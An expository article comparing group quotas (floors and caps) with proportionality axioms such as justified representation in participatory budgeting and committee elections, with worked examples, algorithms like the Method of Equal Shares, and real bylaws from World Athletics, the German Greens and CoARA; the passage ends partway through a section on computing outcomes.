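# Minority quotas and floors in participatory budgeting and committee elections, compared with proportionality axioms

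## Participatory budgeting, committee elections and justified representation

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Porto Alegre in Brazil began it in 1989, and it has since spread to every continent. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, describe the usual process: residents propose projects, the city draws up a shortlist with the cost of each project, residents vote, and the city carries out the winners. Some votes take place inside a single school, while Warsaw's 2023 vote included 138 projects.

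Electing a committee poses much the same problem, with seats in place of money. In both settings a majority can take everything, and there are two broad ways to prevent this. The organisers can name a group before the vote, by district, gender or type of project, and set a group quota for this labelled group, either a floor (the least it must receive) or a cap (the most it may receive). Alternatively, they can choose a voting rule that gives any large, like-minded set of voters its share, whoever those voters turn out to be. Voting theorists express this guarantee as proportionality axioms, which are conditions the outcome must meet.

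### Ballots, costs and the greedy rule

The standard model has n voters, a budget b and a list of projects, each with a cost. Each voter submits an approval ballot, the set of projects they support. An outcome is any set of projects whose total cost is at most b, and the city funds each project in full or not at all. Approval ballots are easy to fill in, but they don't let a voter show that one project matters more than another or object to two candidates serving together.

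If every project costs 1 and the budget is a whole number k, the voters are choosing k projects, which is a committee election with k seats. Researchers developed most of the theory for committees first and later extended it to projects with different costs.

Most cities count the ballots with a greedy rule. Officials sort the projects by number of approvals and go down the list, funding each project that still fits into the remaining budget. Some sort by votes per unit of cost instead, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). The trouble with the rule shows up most clearly in a committee election. Suppose that 100 voters fill 10 seats and fall into four blocks with nothing in common:

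- 60 voters approve the same ten candidates
- 20 voters approve six others
- 10 voters approve two others
- 10 voters approve four others

Each candidate of the largest block has 60 approvals and nobody else has more than 20, so the greedy rule gives all ten seats to the largest block. The other 40 voters get nobody. A proportional committee would have 6, 2, 1 and 1 members from the four blocks. (The example comes, with the smallest block split further, from Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*.)

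*Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes an imaginary city, Circleville, with four districts and $400,000 to spend, where residents vote only for projects in their own district. Northside has the most residents, so its projects get the most votes and use up the whole budget, while the 280,000 people in the other three districts get nothing. Many real cities avoid this by dividing the money among the districts beforehand and holding separate votes, which is a group quota. But then residents cannot vote for a project just across the district boundary, citywide projects do not fit into any one district's vote, and cyclists or parents who live all over the city cannot pool their votes.

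### Justified representation

Proportionality is easy to state when ballots fall into separate blocks. In *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond*, Aziz (2018) says that a block G among n voters should win at least ⌊k·|G|/n⌋ of the k seats, which is its proportional share rounded down, or all its candidates if it has fewer than that. But real ballots overlap. A voter may approve one candidate popular in the first block and another popular in the third, and the formula can't be applied when voters don't divide into separate blocks.

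The justified-representation axioms avoid this problem by applying to every possible set of voters. The entitlement threshold is n/k, the number of voters per seat, also known as the Hare quota; in the example it is 100/10 = 10. A set S of voters is ℓ-cohesive if it has at least ℓ·n/k members and they all approve at least ℓ candidates in common. Such a set is big enough to deserve ℓ seats and agrees on enough candidates to fill them.

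The natural guarantee for an ℓ-cohesive group, that every member approves at least ℓ winners, is sometimes impossible to meet. Lackner and Skowron repeat a counterexample with 12 voters, 3 seats and 4 candidates, where the threshold is 4 voters. Each candidate has exactly four supporters, who form a 1-cohesive group, and two of those supporters approve no other candidate. Satisfying every member of every cohesive group would therefore require electing all four candidates to three seats.

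The axioms in use therefore ask for less. Write W for the winning committee.

- Justified representation (JR): in every 1-cohesive group, at least one member approves at least one candidate in W.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR): for every ℓ and every ℓ-cohesive group, W contains at least ℓ candidates whom some member or other approves.
- Extended justified representation (EJR): for every ℓ and every ℓ-cohesive group, some single member approves at least ℓ candidates in W.

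EJR implies PJR, because if one member of a group approves ℓ winners, the group's members together approve at least ℓ winners. PJR implies JR, because JR is PJR with ℓ = 1.

The greedy committee in the example fails all three. The 20 voters of the second block are well above the threshold and agree on six candidates, yet none of them approves a winner. Requiring JR alone would improve little. A committee with 1, 6, 2 and 1 members from the four blocks satisfies it because every voter approves at least one member, even though 60 percent of the electorate has one seat in ten. For this reason, Lackner and Skowron do not count JR as a proportionality axiom. PJR permits only a division of 6, 2, 1 and 1, because the blocks are 6-, 2-, 1- and 1-cohesive and these claims add up to exactly ten seats. EJR requires the same division here because everyone within a block approves the same candidates.

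PJR and EJR can differ when ballots overlap. In another example with 100 voters and 10 seats, the voters form ten groups of ten. Each group approves its own candidate, and all 100 voters also approve ten shared candidates. Electing the ten separate favourites satisfies PJR, since any 10ℓ voters must come from at least ℓ groups and so collectively approve at least ℓ winners. However, each voter approves only one member of this committee, whereas everyone would approve all ten shared candidates. The committee of separate favourites fails EJR because the whole electorate is 10-cohesive, so at least one voter must approve ten winners.

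EJR guarantees that at least one member of an ℓ-cohesive group approves at least ℓ winners, and it also applies to subgroups. Removing that member leaves a group that is at least (ℓ−1)-cohesive, so someone in it must approve at least ℓ−1 winners. Repeating this argument shows that members of the original group approve at least (ℓ−1)/2 winners on average. The best average that any rule can guarantee is ℓ−1.

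Lackner and Skowron report simulations by Bredereck and colleagues in which groups with a claim to two or more seats were quite rare, and a random committee satisfying JR was likely to satisfy EJR as well. Often many committees satisfied the axioms, and they could differ a great deal. These results suggest treating EJR as a minimum standard that leaves much of the choice open, but the simulations used particular distributions of ballots, so the frequencies may not carry over to every election.

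Dropping the condition that a group must agree gives a stronger requirement, the core. A committee is in the core if there is no set S of voters and set T of candidates, with |S| ≥ |T|·n/k, such that every member of S approves strictly more candidates in T than in the committee. For years, the main open question in the field was whether such a committee always exists. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved that it does in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. The result does not extend to elections where voters can give projects different weights. Peters and colleagues present a six-voter example with equal costs in which no outcome is in the core.

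### Claims on a budget

When projects differ in cost, a group's claim is a sum of money rather than a number of seats, and a set S of the n voters has a claim on |S|/n of the budget. Aziz, Lee and Talmon (2017) made the first attempt to write axioms on this basis in *Proportionally Representative Participatory Budgeting*, and showed that such a requirement can be impossible to meet within the budget. In their example, the budget is 3 and two projects cost 2 each, with two voters approving the first project and two others approving the second. Each pair has a claim on 1.5. If at least one unit must be spent on something each pair approves, the city has to fund both projects, at a cost of 4.

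The way out is to recognise a claim only to projects that the group's share would pay for in full. Let T be a set of projects. A group S is T-cohesive if all its members approve every project in T and T costs no more than the group's share:

cost(T) ≤ (|S|/n)·b

The budgeting version of EJR then requires every T-cohesive group to have a member who approves at least |T| of the funded projects. The budgeting version of PJR requires the city to fund at least |T| projects that are each approved by at least one group member. When all projects cost the same, both definitions reduce to the committee versions.

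Counting projects treats a bench and a sports hall as equally valuable to the people who approve them. This is hard to accept when prices vary as widely as they do in real votes. Peters and colleagues note that in the 2019 vote in the 16th arrondissement of Paris, the most expensive winning project cost €560,000 and received 775 votes, while the cheapest cost €3,000 and received 670. One can instead measure a voter's satisfaction by the cost of the funded projects that the voter approves, or let voters assign utilities. Under either measure, EJR requires that some member of the group get at least as much total value from the outcome as the group agrees that T is worth.

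With such utilities, full EJR can require finding the most valuable set of projects that fits the budget. Suppose a single voter has €10,000. Project X costs €6,000 and is worth 7 to the voter, while Y and Z each cost €5,000 and are worth 5. X has the best value per euro, but buying it leaves too little for Y or Z, so the voter ends with 7. EJR requires 10, which only Y and Z together provide. With many projects this is the knapsack problem, and as Rey and Maly explain, no strongly polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy EJR in general unless P = NP, even for one voter.

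This motivates a weaker version, EJR up to one project, which requires that some member of the group either reaches the required total or would exceed it if the city funded one more project. The purchase of X passes this test, because adding Y would bring the voter to 12. When satisfaction is the number of approved projects, the weaker version is equivalent to EJR, because one extra project can lift a voter above |T| only if the voter already has |T|. *Proportional Budget Allocations* (Los, Christoff and Grossi, 2022) defines a corresponding "up to one" version of PJR.

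Rey and Maly cite a result of Brill and colleagues that on some ballots no outcome satisfies even the relaxed axiom, EJR up to one project, both when one counts projects and when one counts money. A city that wants proportionality therefore has to decide what its residents should get a proportional share of.

### The Method of Equal Shares

The best-known rule that satisfies these budgeting axioms is the Method of Equal Shares, which appears in the earlier papers as "Rule X". It divides the budget equally among the voters and funds projects that their supporters can pay for together. In its simplest form, which counts approved projects, it works like this:

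1. Give each voter b/n of virtual money.
2. For each unfunded project whose supporters have enough money left between them, find the smallest amount ρ such that the supporters cover the cost if each pays ρ, or everything they have left if that is less than ρ.
3. Fund the project with the smallest ρ, collect the payments, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no remaining project has supporters who can pay for it.

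Here is a town with ten voters and €100,000, so €10,000 per voter.

| Project | Cost | Approved by voters | Votes | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports court | €40,000 | 1–7 | 7 | €5,714 |
| Town square | €54,000 | 1–6 | 6 | €9,000 |
| Playground | €15,000 | 1–5 | 5 | €3,000 |
| Cycle path | €25,000 | 6–10 | 5 | €5,000 |
| Reading room | €12,000 | 8–10 | 3 | €4,000 |

The greedy rule funds the sports court and the town square for €94,000, and no other project fits in the remaining budget. Voters 8, 9 and 10 get nothing. Their share of the budget is €30,000 and they all approve a reading room that costs €12,000, so this outcome violates EJR.

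Equal Shares selects the playground first. Voters 1 to 5 pay €3,000 each for it and each have €7,000 left. The reading room is second. Voters 8, 9 and 10 pay €4,000 each for it and each have €6,000 left. The cycle path is third, and voters 6 to 10 pay €5,000 each for it. Voters 6 and 7 then each have €5,000 left, and voters 8, 9 and 10 each have €1,000.

In the fourth round, the sports court would cost its seven supporters €5,714 each, but voters 6 and 7 have only €5,000 each. They pay all of it, and voters 1 to 5 cover the remaining €30,000 at €6,000 each. The town square's supporters now have only €5,000 between them, which is not enough to fund it, so the method stops. It has funded four projects for €92,000, and every voter approves at least two of them.

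The remaining €8,000 is too little for the square. More often, the method stops with enough money left for further projects, and a city then needs another rule for spending it. Rey and Maly say the method nearly always needs such a rule in practice.

The method satisfies EJR because of the order in which it buys projects. As long as the members of a T-cohesive group S all have enough money left, they can buy any unfunded project in T for at most its cost divided by |S| each, and the method never passes over that offer for one that costs more per person. Buying all of T would cost each member at most b/n, which is the money each started with. So the first member who runs short has spent that money at prices no higher than those in T, and by then approves at least |T| funded projects. Peters and colleagues turn this argument into a proof, and show that with general utilities the method satisfies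 EJR up to one project.

### Proportional Approval Voting and Phragmén's rule

Proportional Approval Voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed, is one of two nineteenth-century rules that recur throughout the literature. It gives a voter who approves r winners a score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/r and elects the committee with the highest total. A block's second seat adds half as much as its first, and its third a third as much. In committee elections the rule satisfies EJR and attains the best possible average of ℓ−1, but finding the winning committee is NP-hard.

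Proportional Approval Voting loses its proportionality guarantee once costs differ. Peters and colleagues describe a town with 90,000 residents and $90,000, where 60,000 people approve three projects at $20,000 each and the other 30,000 approve a single project. The town can afford either all three of the majority's projects, with a score of 110,000, or two of them and the minority's project, with a score of 120,000. Proportional Approval Voting picks the second option. But the majority's share of the budget is $60,000, enough for all three of its projects, so the larger group is underrepresented. If all four projects cost $30,000 instead, the affordable combinations and the scores would be the same, but the same choice would be proportional. Any rule that considers only the ballots and the list of affordable combinations, not the prices themselves, must therefore choose a disproportionate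 outcome in one of the two cases.

Phragmén's sequential rule gives every voter virtual money at the same steady rate, starting from zero. As soon as the supporters of a candidate or project together have enough to pay for it, the rule selects it and resets their balances to zero. In participatory budgeting, it stops when the next purchase would exceed the budget. In committee elections, the rule satisfies PJR but can fail EJR. In participatory budgeting, it can also leave most of the budget unspent. For example, if 100 voters all want a $200 project and one of them also wants a $1 project, a budget of $200 buys only the $1 project, because that voter can afford it before the group can afford the larger one.

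Both rules and the Method of Equal Shares give the four blocks 6, 2, 1 and 1 seats. Under Equal Shares, each voter starts with a tenth of the price of a seat, so the 60 voters can buy at most six.

### Three routes to group fairness

None of these rules uses information about who the voters are. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) distinguishes three routes to group fairness, and using no such information places these rules on one of them.

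One way to pursue fairness is to collect personal data about the voters and use it in computing the result. Masařík and colleagues reject this for their own work because it requires sensitive information and because someone has to know in advance which characteristics matter for fairness. Another way is to constrain the outcome, for instance by requiring a gender-balanced committee. They consider such constraints legitimate but insufficient, since the constraints usually don't depend on what the voters want. They instead aggregate the ballots proportionally, so that any set of voters with similar preferences has influence in proportion to its size. An election can also combine quotas with proportional aggregation, though the axioms then need adapting.

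The Swiss town of Aarau provides some evidence that proportional aggregation can fund projects in every district without a district quota. It used Equal Shares in a vote in which 1,703 residents distributed 50,000 Swiss francs, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). *The New Mathematics of Democracy* reports that the method funded at least one project from every district, whereas the greedy rule would have funded only city-wide projects and projects in the central district. Equal Shares did not guarantee this result, which came about because enough residents voted for projects near home. Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have also used the method.

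The basic difference is that a group quota is fixed before anyone votes, while the requirements of a proportionality axiom depend on the ballots. A committee that must include two members from the old town must do so even if hardly anyone approves the candidates who live there. By contrast, if ten voters in the second block of the earlier example switch their approvals to the fourth block's candidates, PJR requires 6, 1, 1 and 2 seats instead of 6, 2, 1 and 1, without any change to the categories. The weakness of an axiom is that a social group, such as women or the residents of a district, can count on its proportional share only to the extent that its members vote alike.

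## Quotas on the kinds of people elected to a committee

An organisation that wants women or small regions on its board can set a minimum number of seats for them in its rules, so the result does not depend on whether people vote alike. Ianovski (2020), in *Electing a committee with dominance constraints*, counts twenty-four countries that reserve seats in parliament for women, and mentions seats for religious groups in Iran and ethnic groups in Croatia. These quotas classify candidates rather than voters, so the winners who fill a quota may not be the candidates that voters in that group supported.

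### Labels, floors and caps

Two teams developed the standard model independently: Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017), in *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints*, and Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2018), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*. Each candidate carries a set of labels, such as "woman", "under 30" or "lives in the old town". For every label i the organisers set a floor and a cap. A committee W with k members is feasible if, for every label,

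floor(i) ≤ number of members of W with label i ≤ cap(i)

The voting rule scores every possible committee, and the feasible committee with the highest score wins. The score may be the total number of approvals that the committee's members received. This score is additive, because each member contributes the same amount whoever else wins. Proportional Approval Voting also fits the model, but its score is not additive.

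Floors and caps cannot express some requirements, such as equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans on a committee that is also open to independents. Setting both numbers at half the seats would shut independents out. Ianovski instead allows comparisons of the form "at least as many Democrats as Republicans". Two of these, one in each direction, keep the parties equal and leave room for others. However, finding the best committee then becomes NP-hard even if no candidate has more than one label, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

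### Filling the floors first

With floors and caps only, an additive score and at most one label per candidate, organisers can find the best committee by hand. Celis and colleagues give this procedure:

1. In each labelled group, elect the top scorers until the group reaches its floor.
2. Rank all the remaining candidates by score.
3. Go down the ranking and elect each candidate whose group is still below its cap, until the committee is full.

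In an election for four seats with a floor of two women, suppose four men have 90, 80, 70 and 60 approvals, and two women have 50 and 40. Step 1 elects both women. The men with 90 and 80 approvals take the other two seats, and the committee's total is 260 approvals. Without the floor, the four men would win with a total of 300.

No feasible committee has more total approvals than one that fills each group's floor with its top scorers and then gives the remaining seats to the highest scorers the caps allow. If a committee includes one woman and leaves out another with more approvals, swapping them raises the total without changing the number of women. So some best committee contains each group's top scorers up to its floor, and only the caps restrict who can fill the remaining seats.

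The floor makes no difference if the group would have reached it anyway. If the two women had received 85 and 75 approvals, step 1 would have elected them and step 3 would have added the men with 90 and 80. These four candidates also have the most approvals overall.

Bredereck and colleagues use a slightly different procedure that also handles nested labels, such as countries within continents. At each step it adds the highest-scoring candidate whose election still allows the committee to be completed. In the example it elects the men with 90 and 80 approvals, passes over the other two men because the last two seats must go to women, and ends with the same committee. The procedure finds the best committee because nested floors and caps create a matroid constraint. This means that if two sets of candidates can each be extended to a feasible committee and one set is larger, some member of the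 larger set can be added to the smaller one and the result can still be extended. Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron (2026) explain in *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* that, in practice, if removing several members would make room for a newcomer, removing one of them is enough.

Proportional Approval Voting is NP-hard even without quotas, and it does not give a fixed ranking of candidates. For nested labels, the step-by-step procedure still reaches at least half of the best feasible score. For a committee with equal numbers of men and women, Bredereck and colleagues improve this guarantee to about 63 percent by adding one man and one woman at a time, always choosing the pair that raises the score most.

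### When candidates carry several labels

Each candidate has a gender, an age and an address, which makes it harder to tell whether quotas on all three can be met together. Suppose a committee has two seats and must include at least one woman, one person under 30 and one resident of the old town. If no candidate fits two of these categories, meeting the floors takes three people, so no feasible committee exists. If a woman under 30 stands, she and an old-town resident can meet all three floors. Whoever writes the bylaws cannot know in advance who will stand, so they may set quotas that no committee can meet.

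Floors alone cause no trouble if they add up to at most k and every group has enough candidates, since the organisers can fill them one after another. Exact numbers, which combine a floor with a cap, are more delicate. Lang and Skowron (2015), in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*, describe a university department that must choose a recruiting committee from these ten people:

| Name | Sex | Research area | Seniority | Affiliation |
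|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | F | A | junior | local |
| Bob | M | A | junior | external |
| Charlie | M | A | senior | local |
| Donna | F | B | senior | external |
| Ernest | M | A | senior | local |
| George | M | A | senior | external |
| Helena | F | B | senior | external |
| John | M | B | junior | external |
| Kevin | M | C | junior | external |
| Laura | F | C | junior | local |

The department wants four members: two women and two men; two people from area A, one from B and one from C; one junior and three seniors; one local and three externals. Each requirement is easy to meet by itself, but no committee meets them all. Kevin and Laura, the only candidates from area C, are both junior, so one of them takes the single junior place and everyone else must be senior. The seniors in area A are all men, so the two members from area A take both men's places, and the member from area C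 must be Laura. Laura is local, so both men must be external, but George is the only external senior in area A.

A computer can settle a case like this by checking all 210 possible committees. For larger elections with many labels, even deciding whether a feasible committee exists is NP-hard. Ianovski gives a short proof, which we can illustrate with a street map. Each junction is a candidate, and each street between two junctions is a label with a floor of one. A candidate has the labels of all the streets that meet at that junction. A feasible committee of size k is then a set of k junctions that includes at least one end of every street. Finding such a set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

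Celis and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even when each candidate has at most three labels and the rules contain only floors or only caps. A fast algorithm exists if no candidate has more than two labels. Bredereck and colleagues similarly find that floors and caps on two independent attributes, such as gender and seniority, are manageable, but that a third attribute makes the problem NP-hard. The problem is still practical to solve when there are few labels. Gender and seniority, for example, produce only four kinds of candidate, so one can try every way of dividing the seats among them and take the top scorers of each kind.

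### The price of diversity

Bredereck and colleagues measure the effect of quotas on the score by dividing the best score of any committee of size k by the best score of any feasible one. They call this ratio the price of diversity. In the example with four men and two women, it is 300/260, or about 1.15. They warn against taking "price" literally, because the score leaves out much of what makes a diverse committee valuable.

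In general, the price has no upper limit. If both seats of a two-member committee must go to candidates with one approval each, while other candidates have 1,000 each, the price is 1,000, and it would be higher if those others had more approvals. An example from Celis and colleagues shows how much a single floor can matter when labels overlap. It has 200 voters, 50 candidates and two seats. Every voter ranks the same two candidates at the top and the same two at the bottom, though the order within each pair varies. Each voter scores the committee by its best member only, from 49 points for a first choice down to 0 for a last. Under one set of quotas, the bottom pair is the only feasible committee, and it scores 200. Lowering one floor from one to zero makes the top pair feasible, with a score of 9,800.

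For balanced committees, which have exactly k/2 members with each of two labels, the price is at most 2, provided that the score f meets two conditions. Adding a member must never lower the score, and a candidate must add no more to a larger committee than to a smaller one contained in it (submodularity). Total approvals and Proportional Approval Voting both satisfy these conditions.

The reason is that half of the best committee always fits into a balanced one. Let O be the best committee without the quota, and split it in any way into two halves, H₁ and H₂, of k/2 members each. Because the score is submodular,

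f(O) ≤ f(H₁) + f(H₂)

so at least one half scores f(O)/2 or more. That half has only k/2 members, so it cannot contain more than k/2 men or more than k/2 women. As long as enough men and women stand, the organisers can keep all of these members and add whoever is missing on each side, and the additions do not lower the score.

Requiring equal numbers of men and women can halve the highest total approval score a committee can reach. If four men have 60 approvals each and two women have none, the best committee of four scores 240 and the best balanced one scores 120. An unequal quota can lower the score further. If there is a third woman with no approvals and three of the four seats are reserved for women, only one man can win, and the best score is 60, a quarter of the score without a quota.

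The average loss may be much smaller. Celis and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections with voters and candidates scattered over four quadrants, and required each quadrant's share of the winners to match its share of the voters. Across five voting rules, the best committee that met the quotas kept between 91.6 and 100 percent of the score possible without them. They also show that quotas lower the score only slightly when each voter favours the candidates of one labelled group, since one winner from every group gives all voters someone they like. A quota for a group whose candidates few voters support could lower the score much more than the simulated quotas did.

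### Softer quotas

Strict quotas produce no committee at all when they conflict. Aziz (2018), in *A Rule for Committee Selection with Soft Diversity Constraints*, instead treats floors as goals to approach as closely as possible. The rule starts from a ranking of the candidates, which may come from votes, and works as follows:

1. While some label is below its floor and seats remain, elect the highest-ranked available candidate with that label. Fill any remaining seats by rank.
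2. Exchange a member for an outsider whenever this brings some label closer to its floor and does not push any other label below its floor or further below it.
3. Replace a member with a higher-ranked outsider whenever the committee does not need the member's labels to reach a floor.

Suppose that only one woman, with 50 approvals, had stood in the earlier example. No committee could then meet a strict floor of two women. Aziz's rule would elect her together with the men with 90, 80 and 70 approvals. The rule also guarantees that if a rejected candidate outranks a member, the member has a label that the committee needs and the candidate lacks, so the candidate can be given a reason for the rejection.

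The rule is fast, but it can miss a floor even when a feasible committee exists, because it exchanges only one person at a time. Suppose that a committee has two seats and should include at least one woman, one person under 30, one tenant, one parent and one cyclist. Four people stand, in this order of rank:

- Ada, a woman and a tenant
- Ben, under 30 and a parent
- Cleo, a woman under 30 who cycles
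- Dan, a tenant and a parent

If the rule begins with the floors for women and under-30s, it elects Ada and Ben, and the committee has no cyclist. Replacing Ada with Cleo would leave the committee without a tenant, and replacing Ben with her would leave it without a parent. Dan does not cycle. No single swap improves the committee, so the rule stops, although Cleo and Dan together would meet all five floors. Aziz points out that allowing swaps of several people at once would make it NP-hard to check whether a committee could still be improved.

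Lang and Skowron replace floors with target shares and choose the committee whose composition comes closest to them. With a single attribute, such as party, their method gives the same result as Hamilton's rule for dividing parliamentary seats. Hamilton's rule gives each party the whole-number part of its exact share, then gives the leftover seats to the parties with the largest remainders.

With several attributes, the closest committee depends on the distance measure. One measure adds up the deviations from all the targets. In the recruiting example, the targets are 50 percent women, 30 percent juniors, 30 percent locals, and 55, 25 and 20 percent from the three research areas. Charlie, Donna, George and Laura differ from the intended four-person committee only in including two locals instead of one, and their deviations add up to 0.6. Lang and Skowron give Charlie, Donna, George and Kevin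 as the closest committee, but their deviations add up to 0.8, so Laura is a better choice than Kevin by this measure.

Another measure counts only the largest deviation. Suppose a panel of two should consist of external senior economists. Two candidates are external but are junior and not economists, and the other two are senior economists from inside the organisation. Minimising the total deviation selects the two insiders, who fully meet two targets and completely miss the third. Minimising the largest deviation selects one candidate of each kind, so the panel half-meets every target.

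Lang and Skowron's method does not use votes on individual candidates. Voters can help set the targets, for example by stating whether they prefer a junior or a senior member, but two candidates with the same labels are interchangeable. The method can also be slow because finding the committee that best matches the targets is generally NP-hard, although Lang and Skowron offer faster approximate methods.

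### Quotas in real bylaws

World Athletics' *Council* page describes a 26-member governing body with a floor for each gender. The floor was seven in the 2019 elections and ten in 2023. From 2027 it will be 13, which requires a balanced committee because the two floors fill all 26 seats. The Council already reached 13 of each gender in 2023. No country may have more than one member, not counting athletes' representatives.

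World Athletics fills these seats in more than one vote. It says its Congress will elect the president, four vice-presidents and 13 individual members in September 2027. The other eight seats belong to the presidents of the six regional associations and two athletes' representatives. If five of those eight people are men, Congress will have to elect eight men and ten women to its 18 seats.

The German Green party, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, sets a floor for women only. Its women's statute, the *Frauenstatut* (2023), requires women to hold at least half the places on every party body and reserves the odd-numbered places on lists for them. Members vote separately on women's places and open places, which resembles the floor-first procedure. Grüne Frankfurt's *Handreichung BDK Delegierte* (2025) gives the example of a local branch with 11 delegates to the party conference, where six places are for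 women and five are open to everyone. Women could therefore win all 11 places, while men have no guaranteed place.

The rounding matters most for the smallest branches. A branch with one delegate has only an odd-numbered place, so it would have to send a woman every time. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Anpassungen in der Satzung nach der Urabstimmung* (2026) sets out a change that members approved in 2026. Under it, such a branch may open the place to everyone for one conference, but not for two in a row. The party is phasing the change in until 2028.

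The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), whose members include universities and research funders, combines more labels. In its rules of procedure, CoARA (2025) sets these quotas for a steering board of up to 11 people:

| Label | Floor | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three world regions | 2 | none |
| Each country | none | 2 |
| Each of six types of organisation | 1 | 4 |
| Women, and likewise men | 25 percent | none |

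Countries lie within regions, so these quotas involve three independent attributes: geography, type of organisation and gender. Three is the smallest number of attributes for which checking feasibility is NP-hard in general, but these elections are small enough that this does not matter. CoARA applies the floors for regions and organisation types only if suitable candidates stand. If a type of organisation still falls short, the chair and the General Assembly decide what to do.

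To elect its Steering Board, CoARA starts with the candidates who have the most votes and then corrects the list for geography, organisation type and gender, in that order. CoARA's *Results of the Steering Board elections, including balancing criteria* documents each correction in the December 2024 election, when ten candidates competed for seven seats. For the geographic correction, region A consists of fifteen EU countries, mostly in central, eastern and southern Europe; region B covers the rest of Europe; and region C covers the rest of the world.

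| Votes | Region | Organisation | Top seven by votes | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | B | Researchers' association | yes | yes |
| 131 | A | University | yes | yes |
| 130 | B | Assessment agency | yes | yes |
| 92 | B | Other non-profit | yes | yes |
| 92 | B | University | yes | no |
| 88 | C | Research centre | yes | yes |
| 86 | B | Research funder | yes | yes |
| 83 | B | University | no | no |
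| 82 | B | University | no | no |
| 82 | A | University | no | yes |

The top seven included only one person from region A. CoARA therefore added the other candidate from that region, who had 82 votes, and removed the lowest-placed candidate from region B, who had 86. This left the board without a research funder, so CoARA reinstated that candidate and instead removed the university candidate from region B with 92 votes. The gender quota required no further change.

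The seven winners had 761 votes in total, compared with 771 for the seven candidates with the most votes, which gives a price of diversity of about 1.01. Removing the candidate with 88 votes would have lost fewer votes than removing the one with 92, but the candidate with 88 was the only one from region C and the only one from a research centre.

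## Spending floors and caps for kinds of projects

A floor of two women has an obvious meaning on a committee, because every member takes one seat. A city that wants to protect a kind of project, such as accessibility works or projects in one neighbourhood, first has to decide what to measure. It can require a minimum number of projects, a minimum amount of money or a minimum amount of satisfaction. For an outcome W and a category C, the quota has the form

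floor(C) ≤ f(W ∩ C) ≤ cap(C)

Here W ∩ C is the set of funded projects in the category, and f is their number, their total cost or the total satisfaction they give voters. If all projects cost the same, a floor on their number is also a floor on spending. If costs differ, the three measures can favour different projects.

### A sign and a ramp

Take a town with ten voters and a budget of 100. Its accessibility category consists of a sign and a ramp.

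| Project | Category | Cost | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports hall | Recreation | 80 | 9 |
| Garden | Recreation | 20 | 5 |
| Sign | Accessibility | 1 | 3 |
| Ramp | Accessibility | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the town funds the affordable set of projects with the most approvals in total, and measures satisfaction by approvals too. The outcome then depends on the floor it sets for accessibility:

| Floor for accessibility | Funded projects | Cost | Approvals |
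|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hall, garden | 100 | 14 |
| One project | Hall, sign | 81 | 12 |
| 15 in money | Hall, ramp | 100 | 11 |
| 3 approvals | Hall, sign | 81 | 12 |
| 4 approvals | Garden, sign, ramp | 41 | 10 |

With a floor of one project, the town can put up the sign without building the ramp. A spending floor of 15 forces it to build the ramp. The sign alone meets a floor of 3 approvals, but the ramp alone does not. A floor of 4 approvals requires both projects, which together cost 21, leaving the town one unit short of what it needs for the hall.

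Each measure has a weakness. The town can meet a floor on the number of projects with token ones. A money floor rewards high prices, since a ramp that costs twice as much counts twice as much. A satisfaction floor depends on the ballots, so it gives little protection to a very small minority. Two wheelchair users add only two approvals to the ramp's total, however badly they need it. The town could instead multiply each project's approvals by its cost, which gives the sign 3 points and the ramp 40. A floor of 10 points would force the town to build the ramp.

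A cap on the other projects does not guarantee spending the way a floor does. If the town capped recreation at 85 to keep 15 for accessibility, it would still fund the hall and the sign and leave 19 unspent.

### Models of category quotas

Patel, Khan and Louis (2020), in *Group Fairness for Knapsack Problems*, study floors and caps on all three measures. They treat budgeting as a knapsack problem, in which a project's value can be the number of people who want it. Each project belongs to exactly one category.

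Other models let projects belong to several categories but offer fewer kinds of quota. Jain, Sornat and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Budgeting with Project Groups*, use spending caps only. Besides the overall budget, every group F of projects has its own limit b(F), and an outcome W must satisfy

cost(W ∩ F) ≤ b(F) for every group F

The city funds the outcome with the most approvals among those that respect all these limits. A feasible outcome always exists when there are only caps, because funding nothing respects every cap, but adding floors can leave no feasible outcome. The town above could not meet both a floor of 15 and a cap of 19 for accessibility, because it can spend only 0, 1, 20 or 21 on those projects.

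In *Designing Participatory Budgeting Mechanisms Grounded in Judgment Aggregation*, Rey, Endriss and de Haan allow both floors and caps, on either the number of projects or their cost. They use judgment aggregation, a general theory of how groups answer linked yes-or-no questions. Each question is whether to fund a particular project, and a logical formula expresses the budget and the quotas. The formula can also express dependencies, such as funding lamps for a path only if the city builds the path.

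This approach can leave out projects that only a minority wants. The Kemeny rule, a standard rule in judgment aggregation, selects the feasible outcome that agrees with the ballots most often, and it treats a missing approval as a vote against. Three voters approve the sign and seven don't, so the rule would leave it out even if the town had money to spare. It would fund such projects only when needed to meet a floor. Rey and colleagues prove that any rule that follows the majority on every project whenever that is feasible can leave usable money unspent. They therefore propose counting only the approvals of funded projects, which makes the Kemeny rule choose the outcome with the most approvals.

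### Finding the best outcome

Trying every set of projects is possible in a small vote. Jain and colleagues report that votes on Stanford University's participatory budgeting platform usually have 10 to 20 projects. Twenty projects form about a million sets, while Warsaw's 138 projects form more than 10⁴¹, which is too many to try.

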